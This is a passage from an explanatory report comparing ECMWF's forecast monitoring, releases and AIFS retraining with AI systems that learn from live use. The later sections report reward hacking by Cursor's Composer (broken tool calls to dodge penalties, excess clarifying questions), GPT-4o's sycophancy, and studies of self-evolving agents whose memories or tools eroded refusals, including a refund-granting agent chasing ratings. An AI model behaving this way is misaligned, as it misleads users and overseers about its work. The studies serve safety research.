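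In every cycle, the system trains a short-term network on about three months of statistics, leaving out the last two days and any anomalies it has already detected. Leaving out the anomalies should prevent a detected fault from being treated as normal, as it would be with the soft thresholds. To detect drift, the system retrains a long-term network every quarter on the past twelve months, in steps of ten days, and keeps a warning only if the statistic has moved steadily in one direction. A drift that pauses or briefly reverses could therefore go undetected, and one that lasts longer than a year could become part of the training data.

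A *random forest*, which combines the results of many decision trees, then classifies the warnings from all data types together. It estimates whether each warning is a false alarm, how severe it is, whether the data caused it, and whether someone needs to act. When the Hunga Tonga volcano erupted in January 2022, the shock wave disturbed readings from many satellites at once. The classifier attributed the warnings to something other than the data, mainly because so many independent sources were affected.

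Dahoui reports fewer false alarms than with the old system, but gives no figures. The classifier was trained mostly on examples from rules that staff had already worked out, and it largely reproduced them. Met Éireann, the Irish weather service, has published figures for a similar autoencoder. *A machine learning approach using autoencoders to perform quality control* (Spohn, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) compares it with expert checks of a year of temperature data. The autoencoder found 79% of the errors the experts had flagged, missed five, and raised six false alarms.

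ECMWF planned to put the new version into operation in 2023, and it is probably in use now. The dashboard article of spring 2024 links to Dahoui's description of it. *Evolution of observations usage in the ECMWF Operational atmospheric NWP system*, a poster by Dahoui, McNally and Kuscu for the centre's fiftieth anniversary, includes a snapshot of the machine-learned detection. Spohn and colleagues also describe it as in use. But in September 2026, ECMWF's monitoring page still described the older method, with soft limits based on twenty days and hard limits that staff adjust by hand.

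According to Spohn and colleagues, the machine-learned checks still run only after the assimilation. The first bad readings can therefore affect an analysis before anyone gets a warning, unless the assimilation's own quality control stops them. Modigliani and colleagues say that AI screening of data before use could help in future.

People find some errors by looking at maps. ECMWF analysts take weekly turns examining the observations, analyses and forecasts and writing a daily report. ECMWF's *How to monitor observations to ensure the best possible forecasts* describes how, in April 2022, they noticed a strange adjustment to the winds over the Indian Ocean and traced it to an Indian weather balloon whose data gave the wrong location. In another case, in October 2021, satellite data revealed false reports of snow caused by cut hay.

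The same staff have many warnings to read. On 4 April 2026, the live alerts page listed around 70 severely persistent warnings for individual land stations. Nearly all concerned humidity, and most of the stations were in South and South-East Asia. It is unlikely that so many neighbouring stations failed together, and Dahoui wrote in 2014 that widespread warnings of this kind probably come from the model or the assimilation. According to the 2021 slides, many alarms require no action. Staff may get used to this and overlook one that needs action.

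### The grid monitor that stayed off

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, published in 2004, a monitoring tool was out of action for most of that afternoon. The tool belonged to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across much of the region.

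The tool was a *state estimator*, which does for a power grid roughly what an analysis does for the atmosphere. Every five minutes, it calculated the voltages and power flows that best fitted the latest measurements. A second program then used the result to test whether the grid could withstand the loss of another line or power station.

At about 12:15, the measurements and the estimate disagreed by more than the accepted limit. A power line in Indiana had gone out of service, but the estimator's model of the grid still included it. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs to look for the problem, corrected the line's status, and ran the estimator manually, getting a good result at about 13:00. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on.

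MISO staff noticed this at about 14:40. They restarted the automatic runs, but the estimator failed again because a line in Ohio had gone out of service at 14:02. That line was in a neighbouring operator's area, and its status did not reach MISO's estimator automatically. An engineer suspected the line, but a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. MISO learned that the line was out only when it called the neighbouring operator at about 15:30.

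By then, two major lines near Cleveland had failed, at 15:05 and 15:32. A third failed at 15:41, just as MISO got its first full set of good results since the early afternoon. The estimator and the program that depended on it were running automatically again by 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread across the region. The task force named poor support from organisations such as MISO as one of four groups of causes, which also included inadequate tree trimming near power lines and failures at the local utility, FirstEnergy.

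## What may change without approval in a forecasting system?

At ECMWF, a program changes the estimate of the atmosphere twice a day without asking anyone. A new version of the forecast model spends most of a year in final tests and needs a decision by the centre's directors. Other parts of the system fall in between:

| What changes | How often | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| State of the atmosphere, satellite bias coefficients, correction for model error | Every 12-hour cycle | The assimilation program |
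| Estimated background errors (B) | Every cycle | A program, from parallel assimilations |
| List of accepted ground stations | Monthly | Analysts, after test runs |
| Satellite data in use | When needed | Staff |
| Model code, fixed parameters, form of the corrections | In releases; the last two major ones were 18 months apart | The directors, on the advice of a working group |

### What the program may adjust by itself

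In variational bias correction (VarBC), each analysis starts from the bias coefficients that the previous one estimated. VarBC has to follow drifts in bias from cycle to cycle, so waiting for a person to approve each step would defeat its purpose. Laloyaux's *Observation and Model Bias Correction* gives the example of a channel on the Meteosat-9 satellite whose bias drifted as ice built up on the sensor.

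ECMWF says its parallel assimilations have supplied the size of the background errors in each assimilation cycle since 2011, and their correlations since 2013. It treats the assumed errors of observations differently. In its Cycle 49r1 release, for example, ECMWF reduced the assumed errors of some radio occultation data, which serve as anchors in the stratosphere, to give them more weight.

Automatic updates have some checks. Before the system issues an analysis, it tests whether the corrections to temperature and wind are abnormally large. If they are, it still makes an update, but it takes the final fields from a full run of the model, which is slower and safer than the approximation it would otherwise use.

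People decide what form the corrections can take. Until May 2026, the correction for model error was constant within each 12-hour window. Cycle 50r1 replaced it with a constant plus a daily rise and fall, and extended it from the stratosphere to the air near the ground. The program now estimates three numbers instead of one, but it can't add a fourth by itself. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, report that the typical difference between the background and temperature readings two metres above the ground fell by 3%. The system can also use those readings from the whole window instead of only the first six hours.

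### The list of accepted data

ECMWF aims to update its exclusion list for ground stations in the second week of each month. In the first week, analysts review the proposed changes, some of which a program has generated, and run the model with them. New stations start on the list while staff assess their quality.

A station can also be excluded because its readings differ a lot from the model, even though the model may be at fault. Excluding it could therefore hide a model error, much as screening can hide a filter's divergence. Staff review these exclusions every month and can reinstate a station that was wrongly excluded.

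Changes to satellite data don't follow the monthly schedule. According to ECMWF's log for 2026, staff excluded a channel on the satellite Metop-C on 15 January because its noise was increasing. On 3 February, they began monitoring the radar and lidar on EarthCARE, a research satellite, before using the data. They activated radio occultation data from Metop-D on 11 March after successful tests, then excluded some of them on 8 April while the satellite moved to a new orbit.

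### How Cycle 50r1 went into operation

*The ECMWF research to operations (R2O) process* (Buizza, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) describes how a new version of the forecasting system moves from research into operational use. Scientists first test their changes separately. A working group from the research and forecast departments then decides which changes to include and merges them step by step so that it can trace problems to their source. The group compares the new version with the current one by running both over the same past period, usually two warm and two cold seasons.

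Once the merged version performs well, the forecast department runs it in real time beside the operational one. A team independent of the developers evaluates it, and the analysts who write the daily weather reports note where the two versions differ. The department also checks that the merged version's results agree with the earlier research tests, since a disagreement could mean something went wrong in the handover. By the end, the main model has usually produced about a year of parallel forecasts.

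Problems found in testing can delay a release. ECMWF planned Cycle 43r3 for 14 April 2017, but tests in December and January exposed faults in changes that staff had already merged. The cycle went into operation on 11 July.

Cycle 50r1 was also late. ECMWF announced it on 10 September 2025 and declared it ready for implementation that month. The new version then ran in parallel while it caught up with real time. In the last phase before the switch, users test their own software on the new forecasts. ECMWF's *Data Support News* (2025) gave late January 2026 as the start of that phase, but it began on 19 February, according to *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026), which still gave April as the expected date of the switch. ECMWF made the switch on 12 May, with the 06 UTC run.

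#### Reading a scorecard

A scorecard compares the two versions for many combinations of variable, height, region and forecast length. Each cell gives the direction of the difference and its statistical confidence. For Cycle 50r1, the scorecard for the single main forecast used more than 420 forecasts from May 2024 to July 2025. The ensemble's used more than 117, each with 50 members. Polichtchouk and colleagues report these changes in both:

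| Forecast | Change in skill |
|---|---|
| Winds in the stratosphere over the equator | Up to 15% better |
| Tropical temperature and wind, about 1.5 and 10 km up | Up to 7% better |
| Cloud cover, dew point, wind over the sea | 1–2% better |
| Humidity, about 10 km up | About 2% worse |
| Height of a pressure level about 20 km up | Up to 15% worse |
| Tropical temperature near the ground | 1–2% worse |

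Some differences will look significant by chance. If two identical versions went through 1,000 independent comparisons, about 50 would pass a 95% test and about three would pass the stricter 99.7% test that the scorecard also marks. The percentages can also change with further testing. In February 2026, Chevallier and colleagues put the main forecast's loss 20 kilometres up at only 0.5–1%, but the ensemble's loss for tropical temperatures near the ground at 1–5%.

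There is no formula for turning the cells into a decision, and some apparent losses come from an intended improvement. The old ensemble sometimes produced false wind extremes, so the developers reduced its spread for surface wind by 15%. The usual ensemble score then worsened by up to 3% for wind and rain. However, that score compares the model's average over several kilometres with a weather station's measurement at one point. When Polichtchouk and colleagues allowed for this mismatch, the two versions scored almost the same for wind, and the loss for rain halved.

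A release can still introduce a fault. Cycle 49r1 raised the resolution of the parallel assimilations, which deepened their tropical cyclones. When the system shifted each ensemble member to centre the ensemble on the main analysis, some members ended up with two storm centres. A test on Tropical Cyclone Freddy, from February 2023, reproduces the error in two members. Cycle 50r1 corrected it by shifting only the large-scale patterns, but by then Cycle 49r1 had been in operation for 18 months.

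### Going back to the old version

On the day of the switch, staff turn off the old version, and the parallel run becomes the operational one. Buizza and colleagues describe how ECMWF approves a release and repairs errors in it, but they don't include a step for returning to the old version. If an error is severe and has a quick fix, staff test the fix on several cases and put it into operation if the results improve. Otherwise, the fix waits for a later release.

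During the parallel run before Cycle 47r1's release, ECMWF staff found a bug in the calculation of some wind-related quantities, but they missed two wrong codes in the output files. The cycle went into operation with those codes on 30 June 2020. ECMWF scheduled a correction for 15 July and kept the new version running in the meantime.

Restoring the old code would probably be the easy part of a rollback. The bias coefficients would have adapted to the new model, and users would have changed their own software. The old version would also need a recent analysis of its own, unless it could start safely from one its successor made. Keeping the old version running for a few weeks after the switch would solve some of these problems, but it would require running two full systems. The long parallel run before a release is therefore the main protection, because the old version is still in use then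 and can be kept by not switching.

The switch also disturbs the monitoring. ECMWF warns that scheduled upgrades can cause sudden jumps in the innovations. Staff can attribute a jump on 12 May to the switch, but a real instrument fault that began the same day would be harder to spot.

### Measuring what a data source contributes

Before staff add or remove a source, they need to know how much it matters. They can test this directly by running the system twice over the same period, with and without that source. The ERA-40 rerun without satellite data was one such test. For Cycle 50r1, Polichtchouk and colleagues tested microwave satellite data that now help to correct the system's estimates of the ocean as well as the air. They compared both runs with ocean temperatures measured by drifting Argo floats over about three months of summer and three of winter. The satellite data made the ocean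 estimates more accurate.

Each such experiment requires months of reruns to test one source. A method that takes less computing estimates each observation's contribution from a single run. It compares a forecast that starts from the analysis with one that starts from the background, and measures both against a later analysis. The difference in their squared errors is the combined benefit of all the observations. A program then traces that benefit back through the forecast model and divides it among the observations. ECMWF's version uses the error of the 24-hour forecast.

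The two methods can give different results even in a simple case. Suppose the St Andrews forecast is again 10 degrees with an error variance of 2.25, and two thermometers, each with an error variance of 1, read 15 and 12. The true temperature is 14, and the next forecast equals the estimate.

| Readings used | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.00 | 16.0 |
| Only the 15 | 13.46 | 0.3 |
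| Only the 12 | 11.38 | 6.8 |
| Both | 12.86 | 1.3 |

Together, the readings reduce the squared error by 14.7. The first moves the estimate by 2.05 degrees and the second by 0.82, so dividing the reduction in proportion to these movements assigns 10.5 to the first and 4.2 to the second. This takes less computation than withholding each reading in turn, but withholding the second reading would have improved the estimate, lowering its squared error from 1.3 to 0.3. The results differ because the proportional method measures a reading's share of the total improvement, while withholding measures what would happen if only that reading were missing.

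A centre also can't judge a thermometer from one morning. The second thermometer would reduce the error variance from 0.69 to 0.41 only on average, so the centre needs many cases whichever method it uses. Based on studies of both kinds, Fowler and colleagues state that satellite radiances improve global forecasts more than any other type of observation. But their own tests showed that the method needing less computation can undervalue anchor observations.

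### What the archive makes it possible to reconstruct

After a fault, staff need to know what the system received, what it did with the data, and which version was running. ECMWF stores the difference between each observation and the background in an observation database. Its screening run processes very large volumes of data solely for monitoring. Analyses and forecasts go into a separate archive, and output files include a number that identifies the model version. Since Cycle 43r3, a searchable record has linked each code change to its tests.

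An investigator can use these records to find out which readings changed an analysis and whether a jump followed a change in the code or the data. Haimberger used stored differences of this kind from ERA-40 to search for jumps in the balloon records. The forecasting system's records can also contain mistakes. In the 2026 log of data changes, a block on the AIRS instrument is listed as starting on 27 January and ending on 5 January, which is probably a typing error.

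After finding a fault, staff have to go back to the last good state and rerun every cycle since then, because each later forecast started from an analysis that the fault had affected. This is feasible because the observations and the code still exist, but it can take a long time. ECMWF began producing ERA6, its next reanalysis, in March 2026 and expects to publish the first part, from 2007 onwards, towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

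### When a better analysis made the AI forecasts worse

ECMWF treats the weights of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) much like model code, keeping them fixed between numbered releases. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes version 1.1.0, which replaced the original on 27 August 2025 to correct a problem with rainfall. An ensemble version started on 1 July 2025. Version 2 of both went live with Cycle 50r1.

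Training has two stages. For version 2 of the ensemble, ECMWF first trained the network for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022. It then *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a smaller, more specific dataset) for 7,900 steps, mostly on recent operational analyses. Fine-tuning helps the model work with the analyses that its forecasts will start from.

Fine-tuning also made the AIFS dependent on details of those analyses. Cycle 50r1 produced more accurate analyses, but version 1 made worse forecasts from them, even though its weights had not changed. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that version 1's errors in temperature near the ground grew by up to 20%.

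*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) tested whether other models had the same problem by running AIFS 1.1 and four models from technology companies on two months of analyses from the old and new cycles. The three models with a fine-tuning stage (GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1) did worse on the new analyses, while the two without one (Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet) performed about the same on both. Five models are too few to prove the cause, but the results are consistent with fine-tuning having fitted some models closely to the old analyses.

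The remedy was to retrain the AIFS on data from the new cycle before the cycle's release. Test runs had produced only five months of such data. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, began by doing a final round of training on the new data alone. Depending on the learning rate, the model either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new patterns. Mixing the new data with older analyses worked better.

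In the Arctic, version 2's errors in temperature near the ground were still up to 30% larger than version 1.1's had been with the old analyses. Cycle 50r1 represents snow on sea ice differently, and the only winter month in the new training data was December. Part of the difference may also come from how the errors were measured, because Chantry and colleagues compared each version with the analyses of its own cycle. The increase in error was less evident in comparisons with observations.

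ECMWF therefore switched both systems on the same day and stopped running the four outside models. In a presentation to users, ECMWF (2026) says that future upgrades of the physical model will very probably require a new AIFS too, although the AIFS can also change between upgrades. It had tentatively scheduled version 3 for the last quarter of 2026. ECMWF is also developing networks that forecast directly from observations, partly to remove this dependence on the physical model. For now, approval of a fixed AI model has to cover both its weights and the system that supplies its input.

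### Neural weights that change with every analysis

A neural network can also correct the physical model instead of replacing it. If the weights stay fixed between releases, the correction belongs with the model code. But 4D-Var can also update the weights with each new set of observations, along with the state. For one temperature x and one weight w, the penalty would be

(x − background)² / 2B + (w − previous w)² / 2P + (observation − forecast from x and w)² / 2R

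where P is the assumed error variance of the previous weight. As in VarBC, a small P makes the weight change slowly.

*Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (Farchi et al., 2022) tested such a scheme on a much simplified two-layer model of the atmosphere. The network that kept learning during the assimilation corrected the model more accurately than one that had learned only from stored data. This is good evidence that the method can work, although a full weather model has many more sources of error that could be mistaken for one another. In May 2026, ECMWF still listed machine-learned corrections to its physical forecasts as a research theme.

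The bias coefficients and the existing correction for model error already change every cycle, so learning without approval has a precedent. But those corrections have a simple form that people chose in advance. A network can represent many more patterns, which makes it more useful but also gives it more ways to absorb an instrument's bias.

Errors in the weights would also last longer than errors in the state. Suppose an instrument reads 1 degree too low for ten days, and in each cycle the network's correction moves 2% of the way towards the faulty readings. By the time staff repair the instrument, the correction is wrong by 0.33 degrees. Halving that error at the same learning rate would take another 17 days of good data. With a gain of 0.5 and no further model error, an error of half a degree in the state would fall below 0.01 degrees in three days.

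## What has gone wrong in AI systems that learn from live use?

ECMWF keeps the weights of its AI forecasting model fixed between releases. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) describes the method and two ways it went wrong. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote the article for Cursor, so the company is the only source for both the results and the failures.

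### From a user's reaction to new weights

Coding agents usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, or reward. Most of this training takes place in simulated coding projects. A simulation can imitate the computer well, but it is much harder to imitate the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results. Cursor therefore also trains on real sessions, in a cycle of about five hours:

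1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint.
2. Programs turn the users' reactions into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts all the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to see whether anything has got significantly worse.
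5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the next cycle uses data from its sessions.

Cursor's updates are timed like data assimilation, but they change the model's parameters, whereas ECMWF's program mostly changes the state. Cursor has to update quickly because feedback is most useful when it concerns the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that using feedback on older versions would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even feedback on the current version is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

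Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays were 10.3% shorter. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, but the improvements are small and believable for such a widely used product. However, the training probably rewards something close to kept edits and fewer dissatisfied messages, so the test mainly confirms that the training achieved its aim. It can't show whether the code became less secure in ways that users didn't notice.

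### Broken tool calls and too many questions

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Composer did this in two ways.

Composer works by calling tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes a call incorrectly and the tool can't run. At first, Cursor discarded examples with these broken calls from the training data. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for a failed attempt.

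The broken calls never reached the training step, so nothing rewarded them directly. They probably became more likely because each penalty made ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely, and the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 100%. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem. They fixed it by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

Screening can also hide a forecasting system's errors, but rejecting a satellite's faulty readings doesn't make the satellite produce more of them. Discarding the examples in Composer's case both hid the fault and made it more common.

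The other problem was that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so any one of these questions could look like good behaviour. But the reward never began to favour edits again as they became rarer, and the share of edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor's staff hadn't caught the problem through monitoring. They changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

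This was drift, since the behaviour changed gradually and nobody intended it, but the cause was closer to bias absorption. The reward systematically treated a missing edit as harmless, so with more sessions Composer would only have learned the same error more thoroughly. Unlike an ordinary bias, which has a fixed size, this one did more damage as Composer's behaviour adapted to it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, whereas real users complain if their work isn't done, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about missing edits, which users can see, but it is less convincing for faults they can't see or don't mind. The argument also depends on the reward "truly captur[ing] what users want", and both hacks happened because it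 didn't.

Slower feedback could make such faults harder to catch. Composer's users now react within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with a person checking every few hours or less often. Feedback should be clearer because users will judge a finished result, but a faulty checkpoint would do more work before anyone checked it. Cursor is also exploring versions for particular organisations, each of which would have fewer users whose feedback could reveal a fault.

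### When users preferred flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update shows what can happen when feedback from live use enters a model's weights, although it was a single release that people had approved rather than continual learning like Composer's training.

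The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

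Some invented scores show how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The total reward depends on how much weight the ratings get:

| Weight of the ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
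| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Above a weight of 40%, the flattering answer scores higher. This is bias absorption, but a small increase in weight can do more harm here than in a weather analysis, where giving a biased thermometer slightly more weight makes the result only slightly worse. In reinforcement learning, it can change which answer scores higher, and further training then keeps pushing the model towards that answer.

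OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good. Its stored tests found no serious problem, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided these impressions were not enough to stop the release, and later said that decision was wrong.

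The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. Checking an analysis against the readings used to make it has the same weakness. The expert testers were more independent, but their impressions weren't quantified.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the problem was clear. Late that night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. They had only one release to undo. In the four days from Thursday to Monday, a system on Composer's fastest schedule would have gone through 19 checkpoints, each trained on reactions to the one before, and staff would have had to find the last good one before restoring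 it.

### Agents that learn from their own notes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise when an agent updates itself. They tested updates to an agent's weights, saved notes, tools and working procedures.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In another, a program called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the steps that an agent followed on harmless programming exercises. The agents' refusals fell in both cases:

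| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful code, before | Harmful code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Working procedure | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

After the agent had stored its strategies, it neither refused nor produced working harmful code for a quarter of the requests. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the rise in harm, although that rise was still large.

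The improved procedure prompted the model for three solutions and then picked one, which is a sensible way to write better programs. But the selection step tended to pick more detailed solutions. When the request was for malicious software, it picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

#### The refund that earned a high rating

Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents would repeat actions that had earned good ratings, even when those actions were wrong for the new case. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In one case, a patient had been shot, and the medical agent offered only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had worked before over the interests of the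 user or the business. Without the history, none of the models did so.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the experiment shows that models will follow a misleading pattern, but not how often one would arise. In a separate simulation, one arose on its own. A customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, the agent had just received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. Ten questions is a small test, but the logs make this explanation convincing.

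This is another case of bias absorption, because customers give higher ratings when they get a refund, whether or not the business owes them one. A note in an agent's memory can keep its full influence every time the agent retrieves it, unlike one bad reading in a weather model. More refunds can also lead to more high ratings, which then go into memory too.

Safety declined more gradually when models trained on data they had generated themselves. Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and solves them, and tested their safety every ten steps. The decline looks much more like the drift in a reanalysis than the sudden change in the refund agent.

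#### Tools that fail in a new setting

An agent that saves its tools for reuse can carry a flaw from a harmless task into a risky one. In one of 25 test cases, an agent first wrote a tool to unpack an archive into a folder. It then had to unpack an archive that might place files outside that folder. Across eight models and all 25 cases, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. This figure doesn't show that reuse made them less safe, because a newly written tool could have had the same flaw.

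*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a harmful influence can stay latent across sessions. For example, a saved tool may work perfectly until the agent uses it for a different task. This is like an error in a forecast model's variable that no instrument observes, except that the tool isn't wrong for its first task.

Agents can also take in tools designed to do harm. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The highest refusal rate among six models was only 7.28%. Weather centres receive many faulty readings, but their quality control was not built mainly to catch deliberately falsified data.

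### Repeating the experiments

Several groups have since found similar effects, some with better controls. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. When the experience came from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models carried out harmful requests more often on all three tests.

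Memories make the text that a model reads longer, which could by itself weaken its attention to safety instructions. To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with additional instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful web requests that the agents carried out, this time with memories that they kept updating:

| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
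|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Almost all of the increase therefore came from what the memories contained. The memories described how to complete tasks and hardly ever when to refuse, because the agents had met nothing they should refuse. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. The harm appeared early in the runs and did not fade, and it kept growing in runs of more than 800 steps.

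Part of the increase came from the agent getting better at carrying out tasks, rather than from a loss of caution. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which memories had changed a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 38.9% of these cases in a simulated household but only 9.1% on the web, the memories had mainly helped the agent write its commands in the right format, so it could finish a task it had previously bungled. The result is just as harmful either way, but more training in refusal might not prevent the cases caused by better formatting.

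The closest parallel in forecasting is the case where accurate balloon readings over land make a model too cold over the sea. Each memory was correct in its original setting, as the balloon readings were over land. Meteorologists can measure how closely errors over land and sea are related, but an agent usually retrieves memories because their wording or subject resembles the new task, and that resemblance is weak evidence of whether the task is safe.

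#### Agents compared with an unchanged twin

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. Their agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional person whose emails, appointments, bank records and other data filled 89 files. During a series of ordinary tasks, an agent could revise its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then stopped the updates and gave the same safety tests to this agent and to a copy that had never updated itself.

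A search program rewrote the tasks in the safety tests to find cases in which the updated agent failed and its twin didn't. The fairest comparison counts every version the program tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and their twins failed 833, or 24%. Even this gap may be too wide, because the search targeted failures in the updated agents. The updated agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests while their twins failed none, but the search makes that comparison exaggerate the difference.

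Updates to tools caused the most failures in the selected tests. One agent, for example, wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. The updates also helped the agents complete more of the test tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7% for their twins), so a developer who looked only at completed tasks would have good reason to keep them.

*DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten generations of updates, in which each accepted version produced the next. Without monitoring or a way to undo updates, 47.41% of the runs accepted at least one harmful update, and safety got worse at some point in 30.39%. Safety was still worse at the end in only 7.76%, which suggests that later updates often repaired the damage. Zhao and colleagues saw no recovery, but they studied different agents and updates.

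*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested the role of memory by removing one that the researchers had built to represent harmful past learning. Attacks on the agents then succeeded much less often. The pattern was similar with a more realistic memory system.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a much larger decline, but on weaker evidence. Task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions about how teams of agents behave. The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted the systems by a stability index that includes how often people had to step in, then reported that the less stable systems needed more human help.

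### Networks that stop learning

A neural network can also gradually lose the ability to learn from new data, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. Psychology studies had shown it by around 2000, but it got little attention while developers trained networks once and then froze them. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) showed that it affects modern methods too.

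Researchers gave a network a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well. Its accuracy reached as high as 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it was doing about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, one of the simplest kinds.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt, even though the floor hadn't changed. Most of the units in the robot's network had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to any input.

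From outside, loss of plasticity looks like filter divergence, because new data have less and less effect. In the worked case of a rising quantity, a designer could raise the gain again by assuming more process noise. But on the picture tasks, the network lost plasticity at every learning rate Dohare and colleagues tried. Ensemble collapse is a closer match, because multiplying a spread of zero doesn't help either. Adding randomness did help the networks, much as additive inflation can restore spread to an ensemble. Loss of plasticity is also easier to notice than divergence, because a network that has stopped learning does badly on new tasks.

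#### How long larger models can keep learning

Most of this evidence came from small networks and image data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every round of eight, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

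All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse immediately after the first round, but a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. The largest model at first got better at learning Vietnamese, by more than 1.5%, since knowing other languages helped. The point at which learning began to suffer followed a rough formula:

number of 5-billion-token blocks = 0.000013 × (number of parameters)^0.83

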